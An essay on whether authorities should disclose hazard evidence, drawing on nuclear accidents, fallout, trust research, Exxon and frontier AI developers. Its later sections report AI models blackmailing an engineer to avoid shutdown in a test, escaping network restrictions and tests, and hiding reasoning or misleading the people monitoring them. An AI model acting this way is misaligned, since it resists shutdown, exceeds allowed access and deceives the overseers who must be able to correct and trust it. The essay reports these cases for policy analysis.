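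The government ordered the evacuation, and the patients on the buses had no say in it, so none of this is good evidence that the public overreacts to evidence of a hazard. Minamisoma is a better example of harm from fear. Part of the city lay in an area where the government had told people to stay indoors, and delivery drivers refused to enter. The mayor appealed for food and fuel in a YouTube video.

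### Harm from the evidence and harm from the advice

| What happened | What people had been told | Would more secrecy have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 144,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island | Reassurance, then contradictory warnings | Perhaps, if nothing had leaked; a clear account might have helped too |
| Patients died while leaving hospitals near Fukushima | To leave at once | No, because the order itself caused the rushed move |
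| Drivers refused to enter Minamisoma | That residents should stay indoors because of radiation | Perhaps, but the drivers would have gone in without knowing the risk |
| Residents of Namie fled to a district under the plume | Nothing about the forecast | No, the forecast could have kept them away |

These cases include no example of people harming themselves after officials gave them sound evidence early, along with advice they could follow, partly because officials have rarely disclosed evidence this way. The cases therefore can't show that such disclosure is safe, but they don't support withholding evidence either.

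The practical lesson for the laboratory is mostly about patients. If 500 of the neighbours are in hospitals and nursing homes, and a rushed move kills one in twenty, 25 people would die to avoid a week of exposure that would kill about two among all 100,000 neighbours. Before announcing anything, the managers should agree with the hospitals on which patients will stay. That might take a few weeks, but not five years.

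### Experiments with frightening information

Experiments can separate the effect of evidence from the confusion around it, because researchers decide who sees what. But they usually measure what people say in a survey rather than what they do.

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) describes a poll of 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. The poll tested the effect of information about *nuclear winter*, the global cooling and crop failure that might follow a large nuclear war. Half of each sample saw infographics on recent nuclear winter research. Everyone then read fictional news of nuclear strikes and said how their government should respond. ScienceAlert noted that the poll had not been peer reviewed.

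Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who had seen the infographics and 13% lower among Britons who had, according to *Opinion Poll Survey*, a summary from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Ingram worked. The differences were larger among supporters of the governing parties, at 36% for Democrats and 33% for Conservatives.

These falls in support must be relative, so they are smaller than they sound. *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* reports that fewer than one in five participants supported retaliation in kind for a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine, so a fall of 16 percentage points would have left almost no American supporters. Support fell from roughly 19% to 16% in the United States and from 22% to 19% in Britain. With 750 people in each group, a gap of at least three points would appear by chance about one time in seven in either country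 if the infographics had no effect. Falls in both countries make a real effect more likely, but the results for party supporters come from even smaller groups.

If the effect is real, learning that a war could be worse than they had thought made people slightly more cautious. A strategist might still consider that harmful, since deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation would come, but this objection is about policy rather than panic.

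Experiments on warnings about AI have also found modest reactions. In "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

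In "Future Shock or Future Shrug?", Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI to transform the economy by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Even the 2026 date did little to change their worries about their jobs or their support for policies to help workers. This is only indirect evidence of how people would react to a catastrophic risk, because losing a job is much less frightening than mass death, and a headline or forecast is much weaker than a test result from the company that built the system. Still, the small reaction is some evidence against the view that the public would panic about AI.

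People may even want more of this information. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 adults in New Zealand about dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Of those surveyed, 66% wanted the government to make specific plans and 60% wanted a commission or agency to monitor the risks and report on them. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support varied little with political views but rose with trust in scientists. However, people who back a plan in a survey may be unwilling to pay for it, and New Zealand is further from most of these dangers than most countries.

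### Overreaction and disagreement

People may reject a risk that experts accept because they have the facts wrong or because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Officials sometimes call the public irrational for doing so. Someone who thinks a nearby laboratory has a 1 in 10 chance of a release each year might be reassured by the published estimate of 1 in 1,000. A neighbour who already knows that estimate might still want the laboratory moved. Repeating the figure won't resolve her disagreement with the managers about what risk to accept.

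In "Perception of Risk" (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings mostly followed expected annual deaths, ranked it twentieth. In related research, the laypeople guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so they weren't simply overestimating the usual death toll. They were thinking about a disastrous year, and also about whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

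A neighbour can have good reasons to weigh the laboratory's 100 expected deaths a year more heavily than 100 deaths on the roads. One release could destroy the whole town, and the vaccines may mostly benefit people who live elsewhere. She may also doubt the official risk estimate of 0.1% a year. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk is a hundred times higher, her average estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, eleven times the official figure.

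But people also make the mistake of treating very different probabilities much alike, which these reasons don't justify. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants typically said they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. It is hard to think of values that would justify paying 70% as much to avoid a risk 99 times smaller. If neighbours treat a 1 in 1,000 risk much as they would treat a 1 in 10 risk, some will give up too much to avoid it.

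The laboratory could reduce this mistake by comparing its figure with risks that the neighbours already know. If 100,000 people are exposed, 100 expected deaths a year gives each neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this way each year, roughly ten times the average American's chance of dying in a road crash. The comparison might show that the neighbours were right to worry, even if officials had hoped it would reassure them.

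## Effects on trust and on democratic choice

Neighbours who take the laboratory's 1 in 1,000 figure calmly may still think less of its managers for running the risk, or more of them for admitting it. Officials who withhold hazard evidence often hope to protect public trust, and they can cite a well-known claim in psychology that trust is much easier to lose than to win.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

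In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that institutions build trust slowly and can destroy it with a single mistake. He and his colleagues gave people 45 statements about the managers of a nuclear plant and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust. Some statements were opposites, such as good and poor record keeping. The negative statements affected people's trust more than the positive ones.

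Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, so *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reanalyzed the full data. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average piece of bad news lowered trust by 4.73 and the average piece of good news raised it by 3.07. If people simply added these effects together, it would take about three pieces of good news to make up for two pieces of bad news.

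Among the individual statements, those about falsified records and a cover-up were some of the most damaging to trust, while one about a serious accident that the staff brought under control did comparatively little harm. The statement that there was no evidence of withheld information was among the weakest pieces of good news, so managers can lose much more trust by hiding something than they gain from a clean record. The strongest good news was that a local board had the authority to close the plant.

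The main objection to Slovic's finding is that he asked about nuclear power, which many people already disliked, and people tend to believe news that fits their views. Eiser and White told participants that six good and six bad events had happened in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. Good news about drug companies raised trust more than bad news lowered it, the reverse of Slovic's asymmetry. There was a similar reversal for vitamins. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, did find Slovic's asymmetry among 396 people in Britain, but they had asked about genetically modified food, which also had many opponents.

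A real disaster is a better test than imagined news. Eiser happened to survey attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and he and his colleagues surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier views still predicted their later ones well. An accident nearer to where they lived might have changed their views more.

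In a small study of nuclear managers, Eiser and White also compared how policies and single events affect trust. On a scale that went up to 3, a good policy raised trust by 1.69 and a bad one lowered it by 1.68, while a single good event raised it by only 0.83. This suggests that the laboratory would gain more trust from a standing rule to publish every risk estimate than from one well-publicised confession.

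### Admitting faults and admitting doubt

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues tested the effects of an authority giving bad news itself. Their 2021 experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Participants read texts about a COVID-19 vaccine that plainly stated its good features, plainly stated its bad ones, or were vague and reassuring.

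Stating bad news about a vaccine plainly made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

The loss of acceptance can cause many deaths. Suppose a vaccine kills 1 in a million people who take it, and the disease kills 1 in 1,000 people who don't. If an honest account of the side effect leads 5% of a population of 10 million to skip the vaccine, about 500 of those 500,000 people die of the disease. Skipping the vaccine prevents, on average, half a death from the side effect.

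Petersen said in Medical Xpress (2021) that trust matters more than anything else for public support for vaccines, and that authorities will need it again for revaccination or the next health crisis. That is plausible, but a survey experiment measures trust soon after people read a text, so it can't show whether a gain in trust lasts until the next crisis.

An authority may also have to admit that it isn't sure of its figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions of the experiments used figures on tigers, global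 temperature and migration.

The table gives the pooled effects of each form of words, compared with stating no uncertainty.

| | Numerical range | Verbal statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

These effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.55 would mean that about 71% of people shown no uncertainty trusted the number more than the average reader of the verbal statement did. The equivalent figure for the numerical range would be 56%, and 50% would mean no effect. The effect of a range on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

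Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a numerical range in an article on the live BBC News website, which reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%. Among 1,531 readers, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made no detectable difference to trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), though trust in the number may have fallen slightly.

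The laboratory's estimate may be ten times too high or too low, so an honest range would be 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, or 10 to 1,000 expected deaths a year. The widest range in the 2020 experiments was about thirteenfold, for a fall in unemployment. Readers might react differently to a hundredfold range for the chance of a disaster in their own town.

Officials can also overstate doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed how it communicated about vaccines. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment based on this change, in which claiming uncertainty about fairly settled science made vaccines seem riskier. The result supports stating only the uncertainty that exists.

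When the news is good, officials can probably gain both acceptance and trust. When it is bad, stating it plainly seems to reduce acceptance somewhat and increase trust somewhat, while vagueness increases neither. Officials should therefore give the figure with a range instead of saying only that it might be higher or lower. Sounding more certain than the evidence allows is also risky, because people lose more trust after a confident announcement if contrary evidence turns up later.

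### Trust in Japan before and after 2011

ERIA, an East Asian research institute, describes a Japanese poll that asked 1,200 people to name the one source of disaster information they trusted most. Before the Fukushima accident, 32.5% chose local government. That share fell to 21.3% three months after the accident and to 16.1% a year later. Very few people had chosen the national government even before the accident.

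In the spring of 2012, Pew Research Center (2012) found that 12% of Japanese thought the national government was having a good influence on the country, down from 50% five years earlier, and 94% thought Tokyo Electric Power's influence was bad. But 89% approved of the Self Defense Force, which had led much of the rescue work, up 22 points from five years earlier, so the Japanese had evidently not lost faith in the whole state. In a 2013 survey, fewer than one in ten trusted the government to manage nuclear power. A researcher told PoliticsHome he had not seen such a level anywhere else.

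It is hard to say how much of this was due to concealment. Officials had withheld the plume forecasts and the worst-case scenario, but three reactors had also melted down, and people would have blamed the government and the company for that even if both had been completely candid.

The timing of the fall helps only a little in explaining it. Trust in local governments fell 16.4 points in ERIA's poll, with 11.2 of those points lost within three months, when the worst-case scenario was still secret. But the public had already learned about the forecasts and the meltdowns by then, and the later loss might reflect a slow clean-up as much as new revelations. Local governments also weren't mainly to blame for the secrecy, since officials in Tokyo had kept the forecasts from the town of Namie too.

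In 2002 Tokyo Electric admitted that it had falsified reactor inspection records. This earlier scandal is closer to a case of concealment without a disaster, but trust in Japan's nuclear policy was already very low, and an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura had killed two workers only three years before.

Slovic's respondents reacted much more strongly to a cover-up than to an accident under control, so concealment probably made a large fall in trust larger, though the surveys can't show by how much. Promising openness afterwards doesn't seem to have repaired much. According to *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion*, a new cabinet's promises of more disclosure did little to ease people's fears of contamination.

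### Fallout and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Ten days later the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had received some radiation during a "routine" test, that nobody had burns and that all were reported well. The claim about burns may have been true that day, since burns took about two weeks to appear. But many people from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, had already felt sick.

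The boat reached port on March 14 with its 23 crewmen suffering from radiation sickness, and a Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, wrongly said that the boat must have been well inside the danger area. One of the crew died that September.

The AEC did not publish a full account of the fallout until February 15, 1955. It said that about 7,000 square miles downwind, an area nearly the size of New Jersey, had received so much fallout that survival might have depended on leaving quickly or taking shelter. It also said that all tests so far had given the average American about as much radiation as one chest X-ray.

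Scientists outside the AEC had already worked out a good deal by then. Chemists in Tokyo found the isotope uranium-237 in the ash from the boat. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat inferred from this that much of the bomb's energy had come from splitting ordinary uranium, which produces large amounts of fallout. Any country that collected the debris could have made the same inference, so silence did little to protect the secret. In the United States, the physicist Ralph Lapp warned readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1954 about how far fallout could spread.

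Over the next few years, the argument shifted from fallout in a war to fallout from tests. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling claimed that testing had already given about 10,000 people leukaemia, and in January 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Edward Teller answered that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous to a person as being an ounce overweight.

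The two claims were closer than they sounded. Pauling's figure meant 1 case for every 280,000 people in a world of 2.8 billion. Teller also doubted that such small doses did any harm, but part of the dispute was about whether a government may impose a tiny risk on everyone alive, which neither man's expertise could settle.

Other scientists gathered evidence that the public could easily understand. In 1958, a citizens' committee in St. Louis, led in part by the biologist Barry Commoner, began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear tests that reaches children mainly through milk. The amounts in the teeth rose as testing increased.

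Public opinion on nuclear testing changed unevenly. In early 1955 only 17% of Americans could tell Gallup's interviewers what fallout was. Two years later about half called it a real danger, and 63% thought the United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs if every other country did. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, ending a three-year pause, most Americans came to support new tests in the atmosphere. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. About 80% of Americans backed it by September.

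The AEC's 1955 account deserves little credit for the treaty. In April 1954, ten months before the account appeared, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had already called for a halt to tests. The fishermen and the independent scientists mattered much more, because without them few people would have connected a distant explosion with their children's milk. The treaty's terms fit that worry, since they banned the tests that spread the most fallout and allowed testing underground. In his televised defence of the treaty, President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia and said "it is not a statistical issue".

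But the treaty's terms have another explanation. The two sides had failed for years to agree on inspections to police a ban on underground tests, while they could detect other tests from a distance. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and both wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Most Americans had wanted a mutual halt in 1957, six years before the treaty.

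Disclosure was probably close to necessary for fallout to become a public issue, and it made a test ban easier to get through the Senate. Diplomacy had more influence on the treaty's timing and limits. The public influenced a decision about fallout but did not gain much control over the arms race. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground. The historian Paul Boyer noted that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and only 16% in 1965.

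### Belief, acceptance and control

Officials often warn that disclosure will damage public confidence. That phrase conflates people's belief in what the authority says, their acceptance of the technology, and their ability to decide about it. One of these can increase while another decreases.

| | Belief in the authority | Acceptance of the technology | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a plain account of a vaccine's faults | Rose | Fell | Each person could refuse the vaccine |
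| Japanese public after Fukushima | Very low | In one newspaper poll, 57% would keep existing plants running but build no more | National elections, though the party friendliest to nuclear power won in 2012 |
| Americans during the fallout dispute | Outside scientists openly contradicted the AEC | Support for testing fell, then recovered after the Soviet tests | Elections and pressure on the Senate |
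| Marshall Islanders after Bravo | No comparable polls | They petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests | No vote in the United States |

The Japanese poll described in *Nuclear Power and Shifts in Japanese Public Opinion* suggests that people will tolerate a technology whose managers they distrust, perhaps because they see no quick replacement for it. People who know about a risk may still have little control over it. The Marshall Islanders had learned about fallout from direct experience, but the United States continued testing there until 1958.

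Acceptance can also fall for good reasons. Suppose two towns each have a pathogen laboratory, one with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Neither laboratory publishes anything, and 80% of the residents of each town accept the one they have. Then both publish, and acceptance falls to 30% in the first town and rises to 90% in the second. Average acceptance drops from 80% to 60%, which could make disclosure look like a mistake, but residents now mostly accept the safer laboratory and reject the one expected to kill an average of 100 people a year. The earlier 80% acceptance in the first town meant little as consent because residents had not been told the risk.

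Disclosure would have failed if acceptance had dropped just as far in the second town, because that would mean residents were reacting to the announcement regardless of the risk. It would also have failed if most people turned down a vaccine that was far safer than the disease. An official can check for this by asking people what they think the risk is and comparing their answers with the published figure.

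In Medical Xpress, Petersen describes the vaccine hesitancy that follows openness as based on reasons. Health authorities can address those reasons, for example by showing that a side effect is rarer than people thought or by improving the vaccine. They will find it much harder to dispel a suspicion that they are hiding something, because people who suspect them have little reason to believe their denials.

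The neighbours still need a way to act on what they learn. If the first laboratory publishes its study and then ignores the 70% who want it closed or moved, it will probably lose whatever trust it gained by publishing. A local board with the power to close the laboratory would give them a way to act, and Slovic's respondents found this measure the most reassuring. The managers may resist it, since the board would probably close a laboratory that only 30% of neighbours accept.

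## What changes when a private developer creates the hazard

Suppose the government sells the pathogen laboratory to a private company. The staff, the filters and the 1 in 1,000 chance of a release each year stay the same, but the neighbours are now less able to learn about the risk or do anything about it.

### What the neighbours lose in the sale

People living near a government laboratory can vote out the politicians responsible for it, whereas a private developer's shareholders choose its directors. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission were also unelected, and they kept the reactor update from the public for years. But Congress controlled the AEC's budget, and it has no such control over a private company's funding. It can still summon the company's executives and pass laws that bind them.

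The neighbours also lose most of their right to request records. The AEC's update became public after about eight years, apparently because campaigners used the Freedom of Information Act, but that law doesn't cover a company's own files. Those files usually become public through a lawsuit or a leak, which can take much longer. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), which predicts that AI developers will have similar incentives.

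A company's owners also benefit more directly from silence than an official does. If investors value a developer at $1 trillion and a bad test result would cut that by 5%, keeping the result quiet is worth $50 billion to them. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how they had to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models weren't unacceptably dangerous. A share sale creates some pressure to disclose, because companies must tell investors about serious risks to the business. Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But such a general statement mostly protects the company from its investors and doesn't reveal which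 test a model failed.

Governments can imprison officials who leak classified material. Companies rely on contracts to keep staff quiet, and these can be almost as effective when staff hold valuable shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed.

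The government may also know less than it did before the sale. When Congress wanted an estimate of reactor accidents, the AEC could ask its own scientists at Brookhaven. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that AI companies, or evaluators they hire to test finished products, do most of the safety checking in AI. The US government tests some models, but mostly those that companies choose to hand over. In April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said the federal government required "zero transparency" from AI companies. A regulator in this position may hesitate to punish a developer that could share less next time.

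A private developer that creates a hazard exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Governments do this too, as the United States did when it tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, but a government can at least claim to act for its own voters.

### Risking lives without asking

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Altman, when he was deciding whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model, to a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

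Häggström sees three differences between Altman and the driver, and he thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty to hold back. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. Second, the possible benefits and the number of lives at stake are both vastly greater. Third, the driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked almost none of the eight billion people concerned.

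Only the last clearly does. A risk that nobody can estimate might be far below 1%, and a larger benefit could justify a larger risk. Häggström replies that the developer should have to show the risk is small before releasing the model. He puts the overall risk from AI development well into double-digit percentages. Many experts would dispute that figure, but his argument about consent doesn't depend on it.

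He asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he rejects an individual veto. A developer can't obtain this consent alone, however much it publishes, because it needs a state that can act on the result.

A defender of the companies could say that legislatures have consented by choosing not to stop them. This is a reasonable reply when legislators know the risk, but it is much weaker when the developer has evidence that legislators have never seen.

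Häggström also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If every new model carried that risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. GPT-5's release in August 2025 without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the risk was 1%, because a release with a 1% risk would cause no catastrophe 99 times out of 100.

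Häggström compares OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. OpenAI thought the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but called for more research. Häggström writes as if the Los Alamos report came before the first atomic test, but it came a year afterwards. OpenAI, however, did release GPT-4 while still unsure whether the model had these abilities.

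### When the state can silence the company

A private company working on nuclear technology may lose the right to decide what to publish, because the law on Restricted Data also covers work the company paid for itself. Under the Department of Energy's rules, a senior official must personally make any decision to classify privately generated information, and must put it in writing. The department must then publish a notice of the decision without revealing the classified information.

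In 2001 it used this power on a laser method of enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex Systems. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, described this as the only known case of its kind. The reason was plainly security, since a cheap, compact way to enrich uranium would help a country build a bomb in secret.

No equivalent law covers AI, and the general classification rules don't apply to test results that remain with the developer. Congress could change this, and there is a case for doing so to stop a company from publishing something like a recipe for a pathogen. But a company, and officials who had encouraged it, might also welcome secrecy that spared it from publishing an embarrassing test. Any such law should therefore exempt risk estimates and accident reports, and keep the notice requirement so that the public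 at least knows when officials have used the power.

### Exxon's projections and its public statements

The best-measured case of a company contradicting its own hazard evidence is that of the oil company ExxonMobil. In "Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" (*Science*, January 2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming that the company's scientists had projected with the warming that occurred.

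They reviewed more than 100 documents, including internal memos and scientific papers by company researchers. They collected the global temperature projections that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003, converted the graphs to numbers, and compared them with the temperatures observed later. A climate model can be right about how carbon dioxide warms the planet but wrong about how much fuel people will burn, so they also ran a test that allowed for the difference between assumed and actual fuel use.

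Between 63% and 83% of the projections matched the later record, depending on the test. Bommasani and colleagues call this "63%-83% accuracy", but it does not measure how close each projection was. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

Supran and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, for example, a projection of 0.15°C would score about 75%. The company's projections averaged 72%. The famous projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

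In public, the company emphasised doubt. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. The industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, did something similar. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the engineer John Laurmann told one of its task forces that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that gave the public a very different picture.

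ExxonMobil has said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong, and it points to a New York court that rejected an investor fraud claim in 2019. The *Science* study had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports campaigns against the company, though anyone can check the study's comparison against the temperature record.

The company's researchers published many papers, and university and government scientists were making similar projections. No one in 1980 could have known which projections would turn out right. But executives knew what their own scientists expected, and Raymond's statements gave listeners no hint of it. So the case is mostly about misleading the public, which is harder to excuse than withholding evidence. It also suggests that a duty to publish would not have been enough, because a company can publish a result in a journal and still dismiss it in an advertisement.

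### Four ways to manage bad news

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to identify four types of harmful practice. A company can influence what research people do, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust the results, or avoid acknowledging the risk. The evidence that AI companies do these things is uneven.

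*Information generation* covers what research people do and how. AI companies carry out a large share of AI safety research and have become less open about the results, according to AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*. They can also decide which models need a published assessment. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, and justified this by saying that the model was not "frontier", as Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* reported. This is good evidence that developers control which models get a published assessment, but not that they abuse that control, since OpenAI may have been right that GPT-4.1 added no new danger.

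*Perceived credibility* is the type that fits Exxon best. It fits the leading AI developers less well, because they have often publicised alarming results themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page report describing how its Claude Opus 4 model, in a fictional test, frequently chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The closest parallel to Exxon's public doubt has come from Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker that supplies AI developers. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that laboratories should close if their models prove unsafe, but called the current fears a distraction.

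The companies' record on *acknowledgment* is mixed. Executives seem more willing to acknowledge that AI is dangerous than to say how dangerous a particular model is. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in August 2026 that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways their developers had not intended (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But none of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded quantified any danger.

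The strongest evidence concerns what outsiders can see. Anthropic and OpenAI use models that nobody outside the companies can examine, keep some research private, and negotiate over what their evaluators may publish.

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, including limiting confidentiality, protecting whistleblowers, requiring experiments, moving risk assessment outside the company and expanding legal privileges. An expanded privilege might, for example, stop victims' lawyers from using a company's internal safety review against it in court. The managers of the pathogen laboratory would then have less reason to avoid studying the filter, but the neighbours might find it harder to prove their case after a release.

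### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually publish safety tests when they release a model, so a model that they never release may leave no public record at all.

In August 2026 Anthropic described one such system, which it called "Model 2", in a risk report. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, and saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

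That explanation is believable, and Anthropic deserves some credit for mentioning the model. But outsiders know about Model 2 only because the company chose to disclose it, and they can't tell how many similar models exist elsewhere. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April over hacking risks, it had already been testing the model internally and had given it to an even smaller group.

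An internal model can be dangerous even if no customer ever uses it. It may write code for its successor or have access to the company's systems. It may also get out of a test and into someone else's computers, as happened several times in 2026. Similarly, the laboratory's neighbours are at risk from the day the pathogen arrives, whether or not the company ever sells a vaccine.

Outsiders also can't see much of the companies' research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote that July that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. Much of this research probably goes unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are minor. Publishing some findings, such as a reliable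 way around a model's safeguards, would help attackers. A company can also withhold a finding because it makes the product look bad, and outsiders can't tell from the lack of a paper which reason applies.

### What staff said in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the models hid how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Sources described tests in which a system was difficult, and at times impossible, to control.

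Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If the model writes whatever its monitors want to see, clean-looking reasoning is weak evidence that it is behaving well. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Some staff thought they could still solve the problems, others wanted to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The companies were discussing whether to keep their strongest models in-house or offer them only for limited purposes, such as scientific research.

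OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The report is serious evidence that many insiders are worried. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the sources were anonymous, the most worried staff are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter, and nobody published the test results. A disclosure by OpenAI supports part of the report. On November 18, the company said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal research model got past its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's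 *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Neither company had decided to stop. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI released two new models on November 17 and a version of one of them for ChatGPT users on November 23. The releases don't contradict the warnings, because different models had alarmed the staff.

### How employees get evidence out

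Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". The employees would need some protection first.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away money they have earned;
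- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Their main complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. A technician at the pathogen laboratory who reports a 1 in 1,000 risk has the same problem if no law forbids that risk.

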